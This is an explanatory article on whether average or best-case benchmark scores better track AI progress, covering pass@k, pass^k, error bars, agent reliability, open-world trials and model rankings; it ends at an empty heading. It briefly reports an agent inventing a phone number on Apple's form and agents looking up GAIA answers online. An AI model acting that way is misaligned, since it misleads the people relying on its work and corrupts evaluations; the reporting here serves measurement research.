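# Best-case and average measures of AI capability: which one tracks progress better

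## What average and best-case scores measure

Researchers track AI progress mainly by comparing how older and newer systems score on sets of tasks. Each score reduces many results to one number, in one of two broad ways. An average score is the mean result over the whole set, including failures. A best-case measure keeps only the best result, such as the best of many attempts or the hardest task a system solved. The choice of measure affects how capable current systems look, how fast they seem to improve and sometimes which system leads.

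The gap between the two can be large. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the best single run by any model had solved 29% of the problems, while models had collectively solved 57% at least once. The 29% is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model's answer to a problem of this kind, while the 57% better shows how many of the problems current models can solve at all.

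### Tasks, attempts and success probabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions, and a metric as a mathematical function that assigns a number to some quality of those outputs. An attempt is one try by one system at one task. A run is one complete pass through the benchmark, normally with one attempt per task.

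Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The basic quantity is therefore the success probability, *p*, which is the chance that a given system solves a given task on one attempt. The system includes both the model and the conditions around the test, which Carro and colleagues call the operational context. These conditions include the settings, the tools, the hardware and the budget of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and changing any of them may change *p*. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budget and help that testers give a system to draw out what it can do.

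Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of *p*, and no number of failures proves that it is zero. In an example from Epoch AI, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it once. Most people would still say that the model can, in some sense, solve the problem.

### From probabilities to scores

If every task has a known success probability and the attempts are independent, three scores follow directly.

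- The average score is the mean of *p* over the tasks.
- pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts, is the mean of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of failing once is 1 − *p*, the chance of failing *k* times in a row is that number to the power *k*, and anything else includes at least one success.
- pass^k, the share of tasks that a system solves in every one of *k* attempts, is the mean of *p*ᵏ.

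Strictly speaking these are expected values, and a real set of runs will scatter around them. With one attempt per task all three are the same number. With more attempts pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Take a benchmark of five tasks and ten attempts at each:

| Success probability on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
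| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean over the five tasks** (average score 0.50) | **0.73** (pass@10) | **0.27** (pass^10) |

The same system scores 0.50 on average, 0.73 on pass@10 and 0.27 on pass^10. The tasks it always solves or always fails don't contribute to the spread, because more attempts don't change the result. Most of the gain in pass@10 comes from the tasks it solves 50% and 10% of the time. The largest part of the drop from the average to pass^10 comes from the task it solves 90% of the time, because it has only about a one in three chance of solving that task ten times in a row.

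Systems with the same average can have different pass@10 and pass^10 scores. A second system with a success probability of 0.5 on each of the five tasks would also average 0.50, but its pass@10 would be 0.999 and its pass^10 0.001. A tester who makes one attempt per task expects the same total from both systems, so telling them apart reliably requires repeated attempts, which cost money.

pass@k also presupposes that guessing almost never works. Epoch AI points out that FrontierMath meets this condition, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions. On a test with four options per question, somebody who guessed blindly ten times would reach a pass@10 of 0.94.

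The best run is the highest total score among several complete runs. It differs from pass@k, although people often use "best of ten" for both. In the five-task example, ten runs together solve four of the five tasks if at least one of them solves the task at 0.1, which happens about 65% of the time. A single run scores four out of five only if it solves the tasks at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance of this is 4.5% for any one run and about 37% for at least one run in ten. The expected best score is about 0.67, against 0.73 for pass@10. The best score in a set of runs never exceeds the pass@k of the same set.

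In one part of *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), AI systems experiment with a small programming language whose real rules contradict its manual, then solve 70 tasks they have not seen before. Each system makes three complete runs and is ranked by its best one. The ranking does not combine the best answer to each task from different runs, because Zhang and colleagues argue that this would produce "an outcome that no agent produced".

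The paper's results also show how far a best run can be from the average. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a best run of 79.0%, a mean of 38.7% and a worst run of 5.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had a best run of 65.7%, a mean of 64.0% and a worst run of 61.4%. Kimi K3 therefore ranks above Qwen3.8-Max by best run but well below it by mean. The top-ranked model also depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by best run, 89.0% to 88.1%, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by mean, 79.5% to 73.5%. The paper acknowledges that three runs per system are too few to estimate either measure precisely, so the exact order deserves little weight. But Kimi K3's scores clearly varied far more than Qwen3.8-Max's under the same conditions, and a single ranking can't show that difference.

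### Four places to take a maximum

"Best case" is more ambiguous than "average" because it can mean the maximum over any of at least four things. Arguments about AI progress often switch between them.

A maximum over attempts is a system's best result from several tries. pass@k takes this maximum separately for each task, while a best-run score takes it over complete runs of the benchmark.

A maximum over tasks is the hardest task that a system has solved. It requires ranking the tasks by difficulty, for instance by how long they take skilled people. It usually involves a maximum over attempts too, because one success is enough to count a task as solved. In the five-task example, the hardest solved task will most often be the one with a success rate of only 0.1. A top-tail score, such as the 90th percentile of a set of results, is similar but depends less on any single success.

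A maximum over elicitation set-ups and budgets measures a system's performance with the prompts, tools and budget that worked best. For example, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath with two token budgets. Under the usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, the model scored 25% and ran over the limit on 3% of the problems. With ten times that budget, it scored 29% and never ran out. The larger budget can explain at most about three of those four points, and the rest was probably ordinary variation between runs. Anyone who tries several set-ups and keeps the best score also selects for lucky runs, unless they repeat each set-up enough times to average out the luck.

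A maximum over models measures what the strongest available system can do. The usual form is the frontier record, the best score any model has reached by a given date, which most charts of AI progress plot. The record can only rise or stay level, so a new model that scores below it has no effect. The pooled solve rate is the share of tasks that at least one model has solved in at least one run. The 57% for FrontierMath is a pooled solve rate, which takes a maximum over attempts, set-ups and models at once.

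| Term | Takes the best over | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | nothing | tasks, and attempts if there are several |
| pass@k | *k* attempts, task by task | tasks |
| pass^k | nothing (one failure in *k* attempts loses the task) | tasks |
| Best run | complete runs | tasks within the run |
| Hardest task solved | tasks, and usually attempts | nothing |
| Frontier record | models up to a date, and often set-ups | tasks |
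| Pooled solve rate | attempts, set-ups and models, task by task | tasks |

As the right-hand column shows, most best-case measures still contain an average. A frontier record on FrontierMath is the highest of many averages over the same problems. One person can therefore say that the best case is improving slowly, and another that it is improving quickly, without contradiction if the first means the frontier record and the second means the hardest problem any model has solved. Even within one benchmark, "best" can mean several things. On FrontierMath in October 2025, it could have meant the 29% of a single run, the 46% that GPT-5 solved at least once over 32 runs, or the pooled 57%.

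### Bounded and skewed scores

Averages and maxima come apart for another reason, which has to do with the scale on which testers record results.

A bounded score has a fixed lowest and highest value, such as 0 and 100%, called the floor and the ceiling. If a system starts at 50% and its odds of solving a typical task double every year, its score rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% over the next five years. The score gains 17 points in the first year and only 3 in the fifth, even though the odds improve at the same rate throughout. Near the floor or the ceiling, a benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Two systems that both score 100% may differ greatly on harder tasks. A best-case score reaches the ceiling earlier than an average does. The system above that solved every task half the time averaged 50%, but its pass@10 was already at the ceiling.

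Skewed scores have a long tail on one side, so a few tasks pull the mean away from the typical task. If a system earns $10, $20, $20, $30 and $920 on five projects, its mean is $200 but its median, the middle value, is $20. One project supplies 92% of the total. If a successor earns twice as much on that project and half as much on each of the others, its mean rises to $376, although it did worse on four projects out of five. An average over scores like these behaves much like a maximum, because the largest result nearly determines it. The usual contrast, in which the average describes the typical task and the maximum describes the exception, holds only when the scores are not too skewed.

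### Typical and maximum performance in people

Psychologists drew a similar distinction, between typical behaviour and maximal performance, long before anyone tested language models. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) lists it among the most common distinctions in testing and credits it to the American psychologist Lee Cronbach. People taking an intelligence test are meant to do as well as they can. Klehe and Latham's *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008) quotes Cronbach as writing in 1960 that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". His example was an employee's courtesy, where what counts is how she behaves when she is not on her best behaviour.

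Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to work in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the items cashiers ordinarily scanned and the entries they voided per shift, and maximum performance by speed and accuracy in a few timed sessions. The two measures were only weakly related. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) pooled the available studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42, which is stronger but still modest. At that correlation, differences in people's maximum performance account for less than a fifth of the variation in their typical performance. The estimate deserves some caution, since Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies measured both kinds of performance in the same way, at the same time and reliably enough for a clean comparison.

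The standard explanation is motivation. According to Sackett, people perform at their maximum when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. Almost everyone then tries hard, so the remaining differences reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 students who looked up product prices in online catalogues for an hour and a half. In the maximum-performance condition, the students were more motivated, but their results depended less on motivation and more on knowledge and skill. Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among business students whose classmates rated their teamwork, where only ability predicted maximum performance but both ability and motivation predicted typical performance.

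The parallel with AI is useful but less close than it looks, because much of the gap between a model's best and average scores comes from chance and the set-up, and the psychologists were careful to exclude chance. Sackett described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand. He said he could make seven free throws out of ten when he concentrated, and that a lucky streak of ten would not have changed his maximum. Klehe and Latham likewise count it as a weakness that several studies treated the highest value people reached under ordinary conditions as the maximum. The best of ten benchmark runs is the same kind of number. An average score over repeated attempts, with the best prompts, tools and budget the testers could find, is closer to Cronbach's maximum.

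## The case for averages

The average score on a benchmark is the chance that a system succeeds when given one try at a randomly chosen task. Extra attempts make the average more precise without changing its expected value, but they raise the expected best score. In the five-task example, the expected average is 0.50 whether the testers make one attempt per task or ten, while pass@k rises to 0.73. A laboratory that ran a benchmark once and a laboratory that ran it ten times can therefore compare their averages directly, but they would have to agree on a number of attempts before comparing their best scores.

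### How precise an average is

Testers can also work out how far an average is likely to be off. If every answer scores 0 or 1 and the tasks are independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the average score and *n* is the number of tasks. A single right-or-wrong result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* results divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of that is the standard error, in the same units as the score. For a score of 29% on 290 problems, 0.29 × 0.71 is about 0.206. Dividing by 290 gives 0.00071, and the square root is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 24% to 34%.

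*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models. When it was published, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average over that population, and he takes that average to be the model's underlying skill.

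On this view, chance affects a model's score through both the choice of questions and the randomness of its answers. If the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance and the randomness of the answers for the other two thirds. Asking each question four times and averaging the results halves the total variance. Even unlimited repetition can remove only the two thirds that comes from the answers, so reducing the variance further requires more questions.

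The simple formula doesn't work when questions come in related groups, such as ten questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten results contain less information than results on ten unrelated questions. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or fails a whole group together, 290 problems in 29 groups of ten amount to 29 observations, and the standard error of a 29% score is 8.4 points instead of 2.7. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the two results tend to fall on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction made the standard error for an Anthropic model 3.05 times as large. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another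 reading test.

The correction comes out too small when there are few groups, as when a benchmark takes its problems from only two to ten sources (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). The same paper cites a 2025 result by Bowyer and colleagues that the usual intervals are unreliable for tests of a few hundred questions or fewer, so even the 2.7 points above are a rough guide.

Repeated runs also make it easy to miscalculate uncertainty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined code-writing systems that had tried the same problems five times each, for 495 runs per system. Treating these as 495 independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as necessary for predicting the score on a rerun of the same problems. When calculated correctly, the 95% interval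 for a model's rank covered two to four positions for every model but one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar result for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, and the paper's wider intervals separated none.

Checking whether intervals overlap can miss real differences, though, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and computing the standard error of the differences. When the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. Even so, under favourable assumptions a benchmark needs about 727 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of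 the time. Miller gives 969 because he uses a variance of 1/9, but his inputs give 1/12. Averages do put models on equal terms, but many gaps on current leaderboards are too small to detect reliably with the number of questions used.

### One exceptional result

Averages also limit how far a single success can lift a system. In *ALE-Bench*, Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) had to choose between an average and the kind of rating that contest sites give to people. The benchmark has 40 past problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, where programmers compete for the best score on tasks, such as routing and scheduling, that have no known perfect solution. A system's rank among the human entrants on a problem determines its "performance" figure, usually between 0 and 3,500. AtCoder combines a person's performances into a rating designed to reward risky strategies and to discourage people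 from submitting only when they expect to do well.

For AI systems, Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend the plain mean of the performances. They argue that one exceptionally high performance can inflate a rating and lead people to overestimate a system's general ability. AI systems also all face the same fixed set of problems, so the rating adds little to the average. Their results show how much the choice matters:

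| | Average performance | Share of problems with a performance of 1,600 or more | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (high) | 1,044 | 5.0% | 1,456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 5.0% | 1,373 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 833 | 0.0% | 1,197 |
| Average human contestant | 1,260 | 23.8% | 1,414 |

o3's rating was slightly higher than the average contestant's, but its average performance was well below theirs, and it reached 1,600 about a fifth as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same average performance, but Gemini's rating was 176 points higher. Gemini reached 1,600 on two of the 40 problems and Claude on none, which probably explains much of that gap. Outliers affect the average less here because performance depends on rank and stays within a limited range. On an open-ended scale, a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean as well.

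### Users who need the same result every time

For some purposes even the average is too generous. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. A second model plays the customer, and the agent has to change an order or a flight booking while following the company's written policy. It succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues accept pass@k for work such as coding, where automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt in a batch. But a customer-service agent has only one chance with each customer and will meet similar requests many times, so they proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

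OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agent tested, solved 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. Pass^8 also reflects how the failures were spread across tasks. It would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks and never the others. GPT-4o was in between. It solved some tasks reliably, but on many others the outcome varied from one conversation to the next.

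Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average, so Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. For a task with eight successes in ten trials, this gives a pass^2 of 28/45, or 0.62, while squaring 0.8 gives 0.64. Two pass^k scores are comparable only if they use the same *k*, a restriction that averages don't have.

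### Reliability and average accuracy

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks can work safely on those and leave the rest to people, while one with a 60% chance on every task has the same average but needs checking every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that average success alone is therefore a poor guide to deployment. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve metrics.

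| Dimension | What the metrics cover | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources | Little improvement; smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats; rewording still hurt several of them |
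| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher on the tasks it solves | Better match in recent models; on GAIA, no clear gain in telling likely successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are | Fewer breaches in recent models; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind |

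Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because averaging would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work such as web research, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. Further runs used five rewordings of the instructions, altered data formats, or tool faults injected with a probability of 20%. The outcome consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the observed success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always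 fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily and overall reliability only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Using the GAIA results in the first draft of the paper, the software company causaLens estimates in *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* that accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, a sevenfold difference.

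That ratio may be unreliable because the draft's consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and the agents had several ways to access GAIA's answers. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version fixes both problems and the general trend still holds.

Reliability also starts higher than accuracy, so it has less room to rise. The tracker lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% for the 15 agents and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, largely because failing every time counts as consistent. The highest accuracy closes 76% of the gap between the lowest accuracy and a perfect score, and the highest reliability closes 58% of the equivalent gap. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than sevenfold.

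In *New Paper*, a summary of the draft for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that agents would reach full reliability in three years on a straight-line projection. They don't believe that projection, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, but they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

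### The choice of tasks

Critics of averages object that the score depends on which tasks the designers include. If a system scores 29% on 290 problems, adding 100 problems that it always solves raises the same system's score to 47%. Faulty tasks also distort the score. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. The agents' accuracy rose substantially without the faulty tasks. The standard error doesn't account for either problem. It measures the variation from drawing questions at random from a population, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that matter from which to sample.

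Defenders of averages can reply that every benchmark score has this weakness. The hardest task solved can't be harder than the hardest task in the set, and adding easy problems also raises pass@k. An average is also less sensitive to a single grading error. One wrongly graded problem in 290 changes it by at most about a third of a percentage point, while the same error can alone determine the "hardest task solved". This reply works best for comparing models on the same tasks. The objection still holds when 29% is read as a measure of ability in mathematics generally.

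### Failures that have nothing to do with ability

Another complaint is that an average counts every failure as a lack of ability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may be able to do a task and still fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a limit on the number of requests or a badly built web page. Testers can remove such obstacles by hand in one long trial but not in hundreds. Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do, partly as an early warning, and they consider average scores poorly suited to that purpose. Four of the six people who wrote the Princeton reliability paper also co-wrote this one, so they evidently see room for both kinds of measurement.

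The Princeton team's own work supports the complaint. When the team audited the software that ran its agents on GAIA, it found that a missing component had made the software fail on every task with an Excel file. In an average, each of those failures would have counted against the model.

The audit also found errors that raised scores, since some agents had looked up the answers online. Taking the best of several attempts would make up for a temporary fault, but it would also count every success obtained by cheating, and it wouldn't have helped with the Excel files, which failed every time. Reading the logs, repairing the set-up and running the test again is a better remedy for both kinds of error.

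Temporary faults may also matter less than the complaint suggests. When tool faults were injected at a rate of 20%, 11 of the 15 agents in the Princeton tracker kept at least 97% of their normal accuracy, and the worst kept 81%. However, an agent could often get past those faults by trying again, while a CAPTCHA may stop it completely. Whether such a failure should count depends on what the average is used for. If a company plans to use the agent on the open web, the agent will meet the same CAPTCHAs there, so the company needs an average that includes those failures.

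Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own trials include too few runs to cleanly rank one model above another, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

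## The case for best-case measures

An average shows how often a system succeeds, but it can obscure what the system can do. A model that solves one problem in a hundred scores 1%, whether that problem was trivial or one that experts had failed to solve for years. A best-case measure distinguishes these two results because it records the hardest problem the model solved.

### A few long tasks instead of many short ones

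Kapoor and colleagues start from the cost of testing. Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It took about two weeks and $20,000. One attempt each at a hundred tasks of that size would cost $2 million per model, so benchmarks with hundreds of tasks have to use shorter, cheaper tasks.

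Proponents of best-case measures argue that only an average requires a large sample. To learn the most that an agent can do, testers can give it one long task, a generous budget and help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. What works today only under such favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and an early demonstration would give companies, public institutions and lawmakers time to prepare. The claim that such abilities may soon spread is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

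Kapoor and colleagues call these trials open-world evaluations. In a typical one, the task would take a person days or weeks, the agent works on real services with real users, and people may step in when it gets stuck. Testers set only one or a few tasks and judge the results mainly by reading the agent's logs. No single feature is essential, so the compiler counts even though the agents wrote it in a closed environment. The ten examples in their survey cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation between cost and difficulty.

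Advocates of best-case measures accept that averages can also overstate ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model can become good at a benchmark without becoming equally good at the work it represents. These advocates cite a 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It found that many AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, would not be acceptable to the software's maintainers.

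### An app in the App Store

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, which include signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public web address, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. The agent had full control of a virtual Mac, with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts.

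The team spent about eight hours and $50 preparing all this. They found faults in the set-up through two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple. They also told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had answered, because the team had set the agent to wake up every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, the agent started, unprompted, to delegate the checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

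People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or the set-up. Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive steps such as two-factor authentication, the OpenClaw software crashed once and needed a restart, and a person had to approve the release. Only the fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details the team had already given it, but after a hint it found a stored access key and carried on.

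The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, which nobody had noticed during the run. The app works, and Apple approved it, although its sound switch does nothing and a screenshot in its App Store listing has visible formatting errors. The team told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

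### What one success shows

The run shows that an agent could get a simple app into the App Store in early 2026 with this set-up and this much help, but it gives very little information about how often that would happen. An agent with a 5% chance of success would succeed on its first attempt one time in 20, so one success in one attempt rules out only probabilities below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Kapoor and colleagues also note that Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

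Even that weak result is enough for some purposes. At a 5% success rate, a spammer would need an average of 20 attempts per published app and could discard the failures. At $25 an attempt, each published app would cost $500 in model fees, plus any cost of waiting for Apple's answer. A company that wants one good app for its customers has to care more about the success rate, and about defects such as a sound switch that does nothing.

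Kapoor and colleagues concede that a single success under good conditions shows feasibility, not reliability. They recommend reporting it with the success rate per dollar, or with pass@k for a large number of attempts. They also want every evaluation to state its cost, since agents keep improving on many tasks as the budget grows. Their own trial reports its cost but not pass@k, because the agent went through Apple's review only once. Ten runs would have cost up to $10,000 and put ten throwaway apps into Apple's review queue, so the advice is easiest to follow on cheap tasks, where it is least needed.

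A published success is even harder to interpret when nobody knows how many attempts came before it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI-written research papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* A developer can submit many papers to a conference, announce the one that gets in and not mention the others. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

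### Human help and repeat runs

Letting people step in makes it harder to tell what the agent did by itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and ask testers to record when, why and how anyone helped. Even a careful record leaves room for judgement. For example, they attributed the OpenClaw crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent, and they say this was a judgement call.

The help weakens the claim that an agent can publish apps alone. It weakens the warning about spam much less, because a spammer can also log in by hand and press the final button.

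Such a run is almost impossible to repeat exactly because the agent works on the open internet, which changes. A year later it may contain guides, code or even a description of the evaluation itself, so a newer model could succeed by looking up the answer. This is a serious weakness in a measure of progress, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves write that the same evaluation a year later is no longer comparable. They recommend publishing the logs, which lets others check the analysis but doesn't make the run repeatable. The logs of a long task can also reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful reading may miss something.

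Testers can also disagree about what counts as success. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, and it passed 99% of a demanding set of tests. But the programs it produced ran slower than those from an established compiler with its optimisations switched off, and users complained that it failed on the simplest possible program out of the box. Admirers compared it with what earlier agents could do, and critics with the work of a good compiler engineer. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the argument would have gone away if Carlini had stated in advance which ability the project was measuring.

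An open-world evaluation is therefore good evidence that something has become possible, but poor evidence of how fast AI is improving. Results across a series of these evaluations would depend on the tasks, the amount of help and changes to the internet, as well as on improvements in the models.

### Decent everywhere or best somewhere

Best-case measures can draw on many runs instead of one. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) applies one to TabArena, a benchmark with thousands of repeated measurements. It compares 27 models on 51 datasets, where the models make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. These are mostly specialised prediction models rather than chatbots or agents, but the problem of combining many results into one ranking is the same.

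TabArena's main score is Elo, a rating system from chess. It treats each dataset as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the smaller error wins, however narrow the margin. The leaderboard also shows each model's average rank and three other summaries. To see what these scores reward, Tschalzev and colleagues added made-up models to the results.

One hypothetical model came sixth on every dataset. It was never the best choice for any of them, but it ranked first on both Elo and average rank. With 28 entrants, it beat 22 of its 27 rivals every time, while the real models did well on some datasets and badly on others. Every real model had an average rank worse than sixth.

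Another made-up model came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it stayed outside the top ten on four of the five main metrics. The exception was the harmonic mean rank, which averages 1/rank and then inverts the result, so that first places count for much more than last places. The arithmetic for 28 entrants and 51 datasets shows the difference:

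| Made-up model | Average rank | Harmonic mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth on all 51 datasets | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| First on 26 datasets, last on 25 | 14.2 | 1.9 |

Lower is better in both columns. Average rank favors the model that always comes sixth, which is the right choice for somebody who has to pick one model before seeing the data. But adding that model to the field would not improve the best available result on any dataset, while adding the other would improve it on 26.

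Tschalzev and colleagues propose identifying which models are needed to reach the best known performance on each dataset. They form a top group from the model with the smallest average error and every model it does not significantly outperform. A model is "irreplaceable" on a dataset if it is alone in the top group, and "sufficient" if it is in the group, whether or not it is alone. It is "fallible" if the median model is significantly better, and "redundant" if it is neither sufficient nor fallible.

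Nine of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one dataset. Some of these, such as CatBoost, do badly on many other datasets. RealMLP, by contrast, rarely does badly. It led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared in 2025, but it reaches the top group on only two datasets and is never the only model in it.

The method can also show when and on which datasets progress happened, which a rising average would hide. When Tschalzev and colleagues added the newer models one by one in order of release, TabPFNv2 became irreplaceable on 17 datasets at once, which they call the first big breakthrough for its type of model. On nine datasets, no newer model has improved on what the older ones could do.

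### Limits of the significance test

These counts depend on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. TabArena splits each dataset into training and test parts 27 or 30 times and measures every model's error on each split. The test takes the difference between two models on every split, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same model. Tschalzev and colleagues call a model significantly better if its lead would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

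Two models can differ in quality even when a test finds no significant difference, because there may be too few measurements to detect the gap. Tschalzev and colleagues admit that treating such models as equal isn't formally correct. Doing so makes the top groups too large and the count of irreplaceable models too low. Two other features of the method push the count up. The splits reuse the same rows of data, so they are not independent, and the leader's advantage can look more certain than it is. The method also picks the leader from the same results it then tests, which favours lucky models.

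With a 5% cut-off, a tiny change in the data can move a model from one category to another. Across 27 models and 51 datasets, some differences will also pass the test by chance, and a family with many entries has more opportunities to benefit. The paper suggests checking several cut-offs and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Irreplaceability also depends on which models are in the comparison. The best model can stop being irreplaceable when a near-copy is released, even though it performs as well as before. Comparing each model only with those that existed at its release avoids this problem. Data leaks can inflate a model's irreplaceability. TabSTAR, another of the models, looks unusually strong, but its developers had trained it on some of the TabArena datasets.

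Even with perfect tests, a user still has to know which model to use. With tabular data this is fairly easy, because the user can set aside some rows, try several models and keep the one with the smallest error on those rows. This takes computing time, but it makes the best case available in practice. A customer-service agent gets only one chance with each customer, so a user can't try several models on the same customer and keep the best.

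### A test result as a lower bound

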